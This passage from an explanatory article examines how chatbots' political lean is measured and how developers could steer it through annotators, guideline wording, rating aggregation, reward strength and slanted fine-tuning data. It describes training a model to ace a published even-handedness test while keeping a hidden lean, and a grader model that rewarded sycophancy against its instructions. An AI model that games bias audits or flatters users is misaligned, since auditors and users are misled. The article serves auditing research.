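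Anthropic responded by trying different judge models. These agreed with one another more often than human graders did, even when one of them was OpenAI's GPT-5. The overall even-handedness scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86. Where the two disagreed, Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked down, in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex or one side got noticeably more persuasive help. The two judges' scores differed most for Llama 4.

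Judges that agree with each other apply a rubric in similar ways, but they could still share a bias, since most models learn from much of the same text. Comparison with people is a better test, and the results are decent but uneven. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the combined scores of three judge models and human ratings, and the two fell on the same side of the issue 80.5% of the time. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models respond to real politicians' social media posts, and a judge correctly identified the stance of 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. Error rates like these matter a lot for a claim about one answer, but little for an average over thousands of answers if the errors fall evenly on both sides.

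The choice of judge can still affect a ranking. When Phan and colleagues had four models score the same answers for consistency of rhetoric, GPT-5.5's score ranged from 27% with Gemini as judge to 42% with Claude as judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by almost five points with Gemini as judge but trailed it by less than half a point with Claude as judge. The model that Phan and colleagues had trained came first under every judge, so changing the judge may reorder models with close scores but doesn't remove large differences.

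### What detecting steering would require

Steering would show up as a change in a score or an unexplained difference between models, so detecting it requires a measure that scores an unchanged model consistently. Current measures often score the same model differently. Anthropic notes that its results for older models vary between system cards because of routine updates to the evaluation, and that repeated runs can differ by more than the reported margins of error. Grok's fall from 96% to 53% on Anthropic's questions could reflect a real change between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, the different judge and settings, or both. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to run the old and new versions side by side with the same questions, judge and settings.

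The measure also has to detect small or narrow changes. Paired Prompts has about nine pairs per topic and gives every pair equal weight. If a developer steered its model on the minimum wage alone and the model failed all nine pairs on that topic, its overall score would fall by only two-thirds of a percentage point. Scores for individual topics would show the change more clearly, if each topic had enough questions. The test would also miss a slant that appears only when users ask an open question, because the model would still write equally good essays for each side.

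Finally, the measure should be hard to train for. Phan and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B to 98% on Anthropic's questions with only about 1,000 training prompts, which were quite different from Anthropic's. They were trying to reduce bias, and by several measures they succeeded. But a developer that wanted to hide a lean could use the same technique to get an excellent even-handedness score while the model's policy preferences still favored one side. Publishing a test lets outsiders check the results, but it also lets developers train on it. An outside auditor could counter this by keeping some questions secret, replacing them regularly, and combining matched requests with forced choices and open questions. A model trained to pass one kind of test would then still have to pass the others.

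## How much does it matter who the annotators are?

A common explanation for a chatbot's left lean is that its annotators lean left and their views reached the model through the preference data. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish this idea. It compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with those of 60 groups of Americans. A similarity score of 1 means that the probabilities a model gives the answer options exactly match the shares of the group that chose them.

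OpenAI's davinci, a pretrained model, was closest to moderates (0.792) and about equally close to liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773). text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI also trained on human feedback, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives. It was less like every political group than davinci was, but it had moved away from liberals the least. Part of the general drop came from the model typically putting more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real groups are divided.

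These results show only a correlation, because post-training introduced annotators, guidelines, example answers and new prompts together, and any of them could have caused the shift. Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the contractors OpenAI had described, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. But they cautioned that they could not conclude much from this match, because the annotators and data behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public. The match also doesn't cover the contractors' politics. AI21's feedback-trained model is another problem for the idea that annotators caused the shift, because it stayed closest to moderates, much like the pretrained models.

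*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a newer comparison, has the same weakness. It placed three pretrained models near the political centre and their assistant versions near strong Democrats, but the two groups differed in much more than the influence of annotators. Pretraining text may matter as well. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that political skew in training text correlates strongly with the stances of most pretrained models.

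Reward models should be a better place to look for annotators' views, since they learn directly from preference data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open-source reward models to score possible answers to survey questions. The scores best matched the opinions of less-educated people from the American South, and matched those of people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. This doesn't fit the simple account that human feedback favours educated liberals. However, developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so some of the pattern may come from pretraining.

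Annotators' politics can make a model lean only if people with different politics grade the same answers differently, and if models trained on each group's grades then behave differently.

### Do liberals and conservatives grade differently?

Who the annotators are matters on some subjects. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people with varied politics rated the toxicity of social media posts. More conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in the African American English dialect as toxic. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs showed the same pattern. The research was about software that detects toxic posts, but chatbot developers ask annotators for similar judgements. OpenAI, for example, asked them to judge whether language was denigrating.

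Ali and colleagues had 1,095 American and German participants each rate five chatbot answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28% higher odds for sensitivity. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because if half of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would.

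In Ali and colleagues' study, participants' politics made no detectable difference to their ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotypical bias. The toxicity result seems to conflict with *Annotators with Attitudes*, but the two studies used different material. Ali and colleagues used prompts about gender, and men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Annotators' backgrounds probably matter most when the text concerns a group or cause they feel strongly about. If so, a politically lopsided team might grade most answers much as any other team would, but differ sharply on a few subjects.

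Even where demographic groups differ on average, knowing a person's group does little to predict how they will grade. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. It trained a language model to predict each person's rating, sometimes giving it the person's age, gender, race and education, and sometimes only an identification number. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the demographic facts helped a little, and the number helped much more because it let the model learn each person's habits. For people the model hadn't encountered, the demographic facts gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

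The small benefit for familiar annotators appeared mainly among those with a combination of traits that nobody else shared. In those cases, the model was using the traits to identify the individual. Among annotators with common profiles, the traits brought no consistent gain.

Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test political views, which could predict ratings of political answers better than age or education does. They cite research on sexist language in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. But people who share a political label still disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and found 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A company that hired only liberals would still receive many conflicting ratings, much of the conflict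 unrelated to party.

### Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether such differences carry over to trained models. They took seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and used DPO to train separate copies on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, with the same number of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labeled each of the copies' new answers as emotionally aware or not.

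Pooled across the seven models, the copies trained on liberal ratings scored 0.049 higher (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. This difference is small, but it is more than half as large as the effect of the training itself. In another experiment, training on all participants' emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models.

Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness had no detectable effect on how toxic the models were (p = 0.500).

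Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, but the models trained on liberal ratings scored higher. Both can be true because DPO uses only which answer in a pair got the higher rating. Suppose a liberal rates two answers 2 and 4, and a conservative rates them 3 and 5. Both prefer the second answer, so their ratings teach the model the same thing. If the conservative had rated them 5 and 4, the model would have learned the opposite preference, and if the conservative had given both a 4, it would have learned nothing. Elle makes the same point about reward models, whose influence on training depends on how they rank answers and not on the absolute scores.

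This explains why the two results are compatible, but not why liberal ratings raised the score more. Ali and colleagues suggest that the groups judge emotional quality differently. Liberals may also have rated emotional awareness more consistently, as they did by a small margin for toxicity, and this would have given the model a clearer signal. Or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as liberals do. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with about 85% of them, but this check is too rough to rule out a bias of five points.

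The experiment also provides little evidence about policy positions, because all the prompts concerned gender and many came from tests designed to provoke harmful answers. A model can respond more warmly to an upset user without becoming more favourable to a higher minimum wage.

Other features of the study make it hard to know how large the effect would be at a company. Only 208 participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative, compared with 587 on the liberal side. Each participant rated five answers, so each side of the comparison can have included at most about 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models were "uncensored" versions, with much of their training to refuse requests removed, and they may have been easier to shift than a commercial chatbot. Participants also received only a one-sentence definition of each quality, with no detailed guideline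 to narrow the range of their ratings.

### Rating scales and disagreement

Developers also have to decide what to do when annotators disagree, which happens often. In the ratings Ali and colleagues collected, people who rated the same answer gave it different scores about 85% of the time. To test how much this decision matters, the researchers trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways, then measured the change in toxicity compared with untrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

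| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Ratings averaged | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. The amount of data could explain some of that advantage, but the loss of dissent under majority vote is a more likely reason. Majority vote and averaging both reduce each answer's roughly three ratings to one, but averaging preserves some of the dissent, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. If two people rate an answer's toxicity at 2 and a third rates it at 5, the average is 3, while the majority rating is 2, the same as if the third person had agreed.

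The rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225, and on yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The researchers made the coarser scales by converting the five-point ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version, which left it with less data. The training algorithm mattered too. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020.

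The handling of disagreement affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, while models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The choice between a five-point and a yes-or-no scale made a difference of 0.044, slightly more than gender. The study has no equivalent comparison for politics, because the gap between liberal and conservative ratings (0.049) is in emotional awareness, scored yes or no, whereas the 0.084 is in toxicity, scored by degree.

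Majority voting could still have a political effect, because it magnifies an imbalance among annotators. Suppose 70% of a company's annotators lean left, and they split along party lines over an answer about the minimum wage. If the company assigns annotators to each answer at random, the left-leaning side will have a majority about 78% of the time with three annotators and about 90% of the time with nine. If the company kept every rating instead, left-leaning annotators would supply 70% of them on average. Two companies with equally lopsided teams could therefore end up with differently slanted preference data if they combine ratings differently.

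### Tests with political outcomes

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) measured political answers directly in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They asked what would happen if Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots and each chatbot learned from its own users. The training step they tested is also how annotators' preferences would reach a model.

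For each of three open models, the researchers trained two copies with DPO. One copy learned from simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. The feedback covered 500 Pew survey questions on which the parties differ most. They then asked both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 41% of these, the copies of GPT-OSS-20B on 21%, and the copies of Mistral-7B on 12%. The researchers repeated the experiment five times for each model, and every time the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers more popular with Democrats on average.

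Much of this difference had no consistent political direction. In a follow-up with a smaller Qwen model, the two copies chose different answers on 31.9% of questions. To measure direction, Törnberg and colleagues took the share of Democrats who gave each chosen answer and subtracted the share of Republicans who did. This margin differed between the two copies by only 5.7 percentage points on average.

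Mixing in feedback from the general population reduced the gap. The copies differed on 16.9% of questions when half of each copy's feedback came from that population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. Because the copies in the second case learned from the same population, 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance. Under a lighter form of training, the politically opposed copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B differed on only 3.1% and 3.8% of questions. The comparison is loose because the smaller model had different training settings, but it suggests that even a very lopsided set of annotators may have little visible effect if the training is light.

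The simulated feedback was also far more partisan than real feedback would be. Each simulated Democrat preferred the available answer most popular among Democrats and rejected the least popular one, and simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. Real people in the same party often disagree. Ali and colleagues, for example, found low agreement among liberals and among conservatives in the ratings they collected. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in commercial models.

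Neither experiment had real people grade answers to policy questions, which is the case that matters most for a company accused of having biased annotators. Ali and colleagues didn't include policy questions, and Törnberg and colleagues didn't use real people. A direct test would have real liberals and conservatives grade answers on subjects such as the minimum wage, under the kind of guideline a company would give them. Until someone runs that test, the best reading is probably that annotators' politics can shift a model's political answers, but that an ordinary, somewhat lopsided team would shift them by much less than the 12% to 41% in the stress test.

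### How companies choose their graders

Annotators are rarely a random sample, even of the people who apply for the work. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI recruited annotators for the 2022 project described earlier, it tended to reject those who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense for a company that wants its guidelines applied as its researchers intended. It also means the annotators' views and the guidelines aren't separate influences, because the same people wrote the guidelines and selected the annotators.

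A screening test like this could produce a politically lopsided team without asking anyone about politics. If the researchers regard certain statements about race as toxic and conservatives are less likely to agree, more conservatives will fail. Screening people by their past ratings is likely to skew a team more effectively than hiring by demographic group, because Orlikowski and colleagues could predict much more from a person's own ratings than from their demographics. A developer that wanted to steer its model could use the same method deliberately, and a list of its annotators' ages, genders and degrees wouldn't reveal it.

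Ali and colleagues changed the graders and kept the rules fixed. To separate the influence of the graders from that of the rules, researchers also need experiments that change only the rules.

Whose judgement counts is still a question when a model does the grading. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, and compared the results with the ratings of different groups of people. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings came closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' similarity to White annotators and their similarity to Black annotators was 0.089 for pretrained models and 0.047 for models also trained to follow instructions.

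Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) were less concerned in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared labels from three models with those of human annotators in four datasets, and the models' estimated chance of agreeing with any group was between 46% and 55%. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their gender, race or education did. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Occhipinti and colleagues used the same offensiveness and politeness datasets, so the preference they found for white annotators' judgements may partly reflect those datasets.

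A developer might try to correct such a tilt by telling the model to grade as a member of an under-represented group would. When Occhipinti and colleagues tried this, the models' ratings tended to move towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Neither they nor Brown and colleagues compared models with annotators of different political views, so it isn't known whether a model grader left to its own judgement would agree more often with liberals or conservatives.

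## How much does the wording of the guidelines matter?

A developer that wants different political answers from its model can rewrite the annotation guidelines instead of replacing the annotators. A new sentence in the guidelines may change only a small share of the annotators' choices, but in theory, training can turn that into a much larger change in the model's answers.

### How training amplifies a small majority

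Suppose a model can answer the question about raising the minimum wage in two ways. Answer A stresses higher pay, and answer B stresses lost jobs. Let p be the share of graders who prefer B. In a reward model that fits their choices exactly, the gap between the two answers' scores is:

score of B − score of A = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If graders split evenly, p is 0.5 and the gap is zero. If more than half prefer B, B gets the higher score.

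During reinforcement learning, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model is a number called β (beta). A high β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a low β lets the scores change it more. Under perfect training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where e is about 2.718. For two answers, this gives:

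new odds of B = old odds of B × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The odds of B are the probability that the model gives B divided by the probability that it gives A. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that this formula holds for perfect training with either reinforcement learning or DPO. The exponent is 1/β, so halving β squares the multiplier.

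Now suppose the developer adds a rule favouring answers that discuss the effect on small employers. One annotator in five always follows it and picks B. The others ignore it and split evenly, so p is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and p / (1 − p) is 1.5. The odds of B rise by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1, and by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, at β = 0.1. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would give B 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

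The lower value of β is more realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and perfect training at β = 0.1 produces a model that gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) covers the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the model gives only the majority's answer.

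The table shows the same calculation for other levels of compliance, again assuming the remaining annotators split evenly. The last column is for a model that gave answer B only 10% of the time before training.

| Annotators who always follow the rule | p | Odds multiplied by, at β = 1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | New share of B, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.505 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 12% |
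| 5% | 0.525 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.600 | 1.5 | 58 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.750 | 3 | 59,000 | over 99.9% |

A rule can matter even more when it changes which side has the majority. If 60% of annotators prefer A without the rule, training at β = 0.1 makes the odds of B about 58 times smaller. If a fifth of them then follow a rule that favors B, the share choosing B rises from 40% to 52%, and the same training more than doubles the odds of B.

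A rule has much less effect where the starting model already gives the same answer almost every time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the same process for any behaviour, with agreement with users' false beliefs as their main example, and showed that the change depends partly on how evenly the model's answers were split to begin with. If it gave answer B once in 10,000 times, multiplying the odds by 58 would raise B only to about 0.6%. They also point out that this stage of training can only amplify a tilt already present in the scores. A rule that annotators ignore therefore has no effect, however low β is.

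### Why real training stops short

Real training doesn't come close to this ideal. Chen and colleagues tested four open chat models on pairs of answers. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 40% to 54% of pairs, which was 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect training would have achieved. They also trained a small model with DPO. By the time the model began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that it had initially ranked the wrong way round. Mostly, DPO increased the model's preference for answers that it already ranked higher. These models are small and old by current standards, so the gap may be narrower today.

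A political rule also applies to few comparisons if most of the preference data isn't about politics. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular preference datasets and found that the models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion barely changed. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so the choice between them carried almost no political information.

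The researchers then had a model write pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised a small Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 53 percentage points. When they swapped the labels, the model moved towards opposing immigration, but opposition didn't become its main stance. The model had started with a low probability of opposing immigration, and DPO makes a model stay close to its starting point.

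PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, hardly moved the same model in either direction, although in theory it should produce the same result as DPO. Bhatia and colleagues also report that lowering β increased the movement under PPO, as the formula predicts, but reduced it under DPO, contrary to the formula. The formula therefore helps explain why a small majority can matter, but someone who knew a company's guideline, its annotators' compliance and its β still couldn't calculate how far its model had moved.

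Bhatia and colleagues found that training on example answers set most of a model's stances and that later preference training rarely changed them. An instruction to annotators about how to write an answer on immigration could therefore matter more than one about how to rank two answers.

### Two models that differ only in their constitution

Testing the effect of wording requires training two models in the same way except for the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Both models had the same pretraining, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, settings and random seed. One was trained with the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude at the time, and the other with one written by members of the public.

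To produce the second constitution, 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers reworded the most widely supported ones as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", and included 95 separate ideas to match Anthropic's version. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. One of its principles was to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic".

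Huang and colleagues compared both models' answers with those of Americans from very liberal to very conservative, using survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. Changing the constitution did not measurably shift the model toward liberals or conservatives. However, the answers of the model with the public constitution were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group. The researchers think this is because that model more often declined to give an opinion.

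The constitution had clearer effects on other behaviour. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine measures of a stereotype test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more willing to answer controversial factual questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The two models had nearly identical scores in tests of knowledge and mathematics.

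This doesn't show that wording has little effect on political lean, mainly because of how the researchers selected the public's proposals. They used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a proposal, and multiplied the two shares. A proposal needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, so at least 72% of each group had to agree with it. One with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would have scored only 0.38. This was a sensible way to write a constitution that most people could accept, but it removed the kind of partisan rule that a developer would use for steering.

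The researchers also used the same set of prompts about harmful behaviour for both constitutions, and they acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. Few of those prompts are likely to have resembled a question about the minimum wage. The researchers trained only one model per constitution, so it isn't clear how much two models trained on the same constitution with different random seeds would differ. This uncertainty applies to both the improvement in social bias and the lack of a political shift.

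A rule that makes a model more impartial can still leave some of its political lean. Suppose a model answers the wage question with a focus on pay 60% of the time, a focus on jobs 20% and a balance of the two 20%. A new rule raises the balanced answer's score and treats the other two equally. If training makes the balanced answer ten times more likely relative to each of the others, the model will give it about 71% of the time, the pay-focused answer 21% and the jobs-focused answer 7%. One-sided answers are now much rarer, but pay-focused ones still outnumber jobs-focused ones by three to one. A partisan rule would change that ratio because it would score the two one-sided answers differently.

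Some instructions fail to improve even the behaviour they target. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) used four constitutions to improve how a model communicates with patients in medical interviews, and asked 215 people to compare the results. More detailed constitutions produced better results on emotional qualities, but none did better than the baseline at gathering and giving information. The study wasn't about politics, but it suggests that a developer can't assume a longer or more precise rule will work.

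### How a definition changes a grade

A rule can affect training only if it changes the grades. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of how much a definition can change a model's judgement. The study used language models to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on 16 scales from −10 to +10. Gemini and Grok first scored the parties with only the labels at the two ends of each scale, then scored them again with written definitions.

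In the first round, one of the models gave Likud, an Israeli party, +4 for commitment to liberal democracy because it counted holding elections as evidence of that commitment. The written definition specified that the scale also covered how a party uses power, and this change moved Likud's score to −3, in the undemocratic half of the scale.

Most scores moved less than this. Across 376 scores that the two models gave both with and without definitions, the average change was 1.79 points, and 19% changed by three points or more. Some of this change may be ordinary variation, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But the definitions also reduced the average gap between the two models' scores from 2.81 points to 2.50. In a larger comparison with eight models, the gap fell from 2.43 to 2.12.

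Gara argues that the definitions must have clarified the scales, because definitions that merely pushed the models in an arbitrary direction would not have made them agree more. That is plausible, but Gara also accepts that the models could have converged on a slant in the definitions instead of on the right answer. A precise but partisan definition could also increase agreement, and more agreement gives a rule a stronger effect in training. In the two-answer example, if a clearer definition raised the share of graders who prefer B from 60% to 70%, the multiplier at β = 0.1 would rise from about 58 to about 4,800.

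A term left undefined can have the opposite effect. The models disagreed most about Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government and now rules the country. On a scale for a party's stance towards the state's "foundational order", five models put it at −9 or −10, and four put it between +7 and +8. They agreed on the facts, but some scored its attitude to the old order and others its attitude to the new one. Whoever writes the definition could settle the disagreement by specifying which order counts, without sounding partisan. Terms in the known guidelines leave similar room for interpretation, including "woke ideology" in xAI's documents and the "complex" issues in Anthropic's traits.

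Gara's study had models grade parties but didn't train anything on the grades. In training, a definition that lowered every answer's score equally would have no effect, as with annotators' ratings. Scores given with and without the definitions had a correlation of about 0.90, and most parties stayed in roughly the same order. The effect on training would therefore probably come from the minority of grades that moved a lot, as Likud's did.

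### Would a partisan rule do more?

A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one under a partisan rule and the other under the same rule with the political sides reversed. A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that does this and isolates the effect of the wording, although one may exist. Companies don't appear to have published this evidence either. Anthropic, for example, published the political traits it trains Claude on without a comparison of Claude's answers before and after that training.

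The closest experiment changed the weights of political criteria instead of their wording. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had Claude Opus 4.7 convert Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria that a model could score separately. One criterion measured how fully an answer developed liberal arguments, and another did the same for conservative arguments. An answer's total was a weighted sum of its scores, so the researchers could increase the weight on either criterion without changing the others.

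They used 1,000 political questions, each with a set of candidate answers that varied in slant. For each question, they selected the answer with the highest weighted total and trained the model to imitate it. They then shifted weight from one side to the other and repeated the process with the same questions and candidate answers.

All three models in the experiment (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) gave more conservative answers as the weight on conservative arguments rose. The effect extended to seven subjects left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen covered at least as wide a range from liberal to conservative as the existing models tested for comparison. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the models' answers were, and scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable. A company's usual safety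 and capability tests might therefore miss a political shift like this.

These results show that a developer can shift a model's politics a lot by changing what its grading system rewards. A sentence in a guideline would probably have a smaller effect. A computer applies a weight exactly and to every answer, whereas people forget, misread or resist instructions. The candidate answers also deliberately included clearly slanted ones, so there was always a slanted answer for the new weights to favour. In ordinary training, a rule favouring conservative arguments has no effect when neither answer being compared contains any. The final step also trained models to imitate complete slanted answers, which may teach them more than a preference between two answers does.

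The same study shows how far a model grader can depart from its instructions. Gaebler and colleagues gave each of the three models the full constitution and asked it to rank answers by how well they followed it. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Yet the weights that best explained Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, while those for Qwen were close to neutral and those for GPT-OSS penalised it. The text was identical, so the difference came from the graders and the answers they were ranking. A partisan rule might also have quite different effects at two companies that worded it identically.

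The experiment by Bhatia and colleagues provides a second approximation. Marking every pro-immigration answer as preferred produces the same data as if all annotators obeyed a rule to prefer such answers, and swapping the labels produces the data for the opposite rule. If the pattern under DPO holds for larger models, a rule that reinforces a model's existing lean would be more effective than one meant to reverse it, so a left-leaning model would be easier to push further left than to move to the right.

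A partisan rule could thus have a much larger effect on a model's political lean than the public constitution did. Definitions can change the grades a model gives, and changes in what the grades reward can shift a trained model's politics. But these findings come from separate experiments with different models and tasks, and none measured how changing one sentence in a guideline affects both the grades and the trained model's answers. Such an experiment looks feasible, since Gaebler and colleagues trained and released 445 fine-tuned versions of their models. Researchers could give the same grader the same pairs of answers under two versions of one sentence, record how many of its choices changed, and train a model on each set of choices. They would also need to train several models under each version to find out how much the models' politics vary when the wording stays the same.

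## How little slanted training data does it take, and how far does the lean spread?

Bhatia and colleagues found that models acquired most of their stances from training on example answers, so guidelines may affect a model's politics most through the answers that annotators write. Several research groups have trained models on deliberately slanted answers. Their experiments indicate what a determined developer could achieve and how far a slant on one subject spreads to others.

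### Two hundred answers about economics

The most detailed of these experiments began with 200 questions about economics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, had a language model write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each question. To produce the slant, they gave the model a short description of whom to write as, such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. That description worked like an annotation guideline, though a model probably follows one more reliably than a team of people would.

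The answers are in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for instance, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment, and the left-leaning one stresses that taxes on wealth and capital gains reduce inequality. The researchers consider both defensible and checked that none of the answers covered other subjects. The answers also passed automated moderation.

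They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small number of examples. Before and after it, they asked questions on ten subjects outside economics, and GPT-4.1 acted as judge model, scoring each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The measure of change is:

shift = average lean score after fine-tuning − average lean score before

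The table gives the results for four subjects and the average for all ten. A negative shift is a move to the right.

| Subject | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

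Graham and colleagues call this spread ideological generalisation. They think the model infers what kind of person would give the economics answers, then answers other questions as that person would. The lean even reached everyday topics such as holiday plans and food, where "left" and "right" presumably mean little more than fitting stereotypes of how liberals and conservatives live.

As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions on hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these questions barely moved, so fine-tuning had not pushed every score in one direction.

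One result suggests that word association plays some part in how the lean spreads. When the models had to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork, the original GPT-4.1 chose right 44.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning economics and 36.1% for the copy trained on left-leaning economics.

GPT-4.1 was judging copies of itself, so the researchers also ran two tests without a judge. In forced choices between a left-wing and a right-wing option, the left-trained copy picked the left-wing one 84% of the time and the right-trained copy 23%. For the other test, they used survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled, and calculated each model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. The original model scored 0.047, the left-trained copy 0.072 and the right-trained copy 0.008. By this measure,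 right-leaning training nearly erased the model's Democratic lean but didn't give it a Republican one, even though the same copy looked firmly right-wing in the forced choices.

Steering could be easier to notice when the lean spreads from the minimum wage to criminal justice and the environment, because a broad test then has more chances to detect it.

### Comparison with prompting

Fine-tuning changed the model's answers more than few-shot prompting did, where a developer puts a few sample questions and answers in the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples, with an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on all topics, and averaged the results over five different draws of examples. They call the gap between the fine-tuned shift and the prompted one amplification. This is separate from the way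 reinforcement learning magnifies a small majority among graders.

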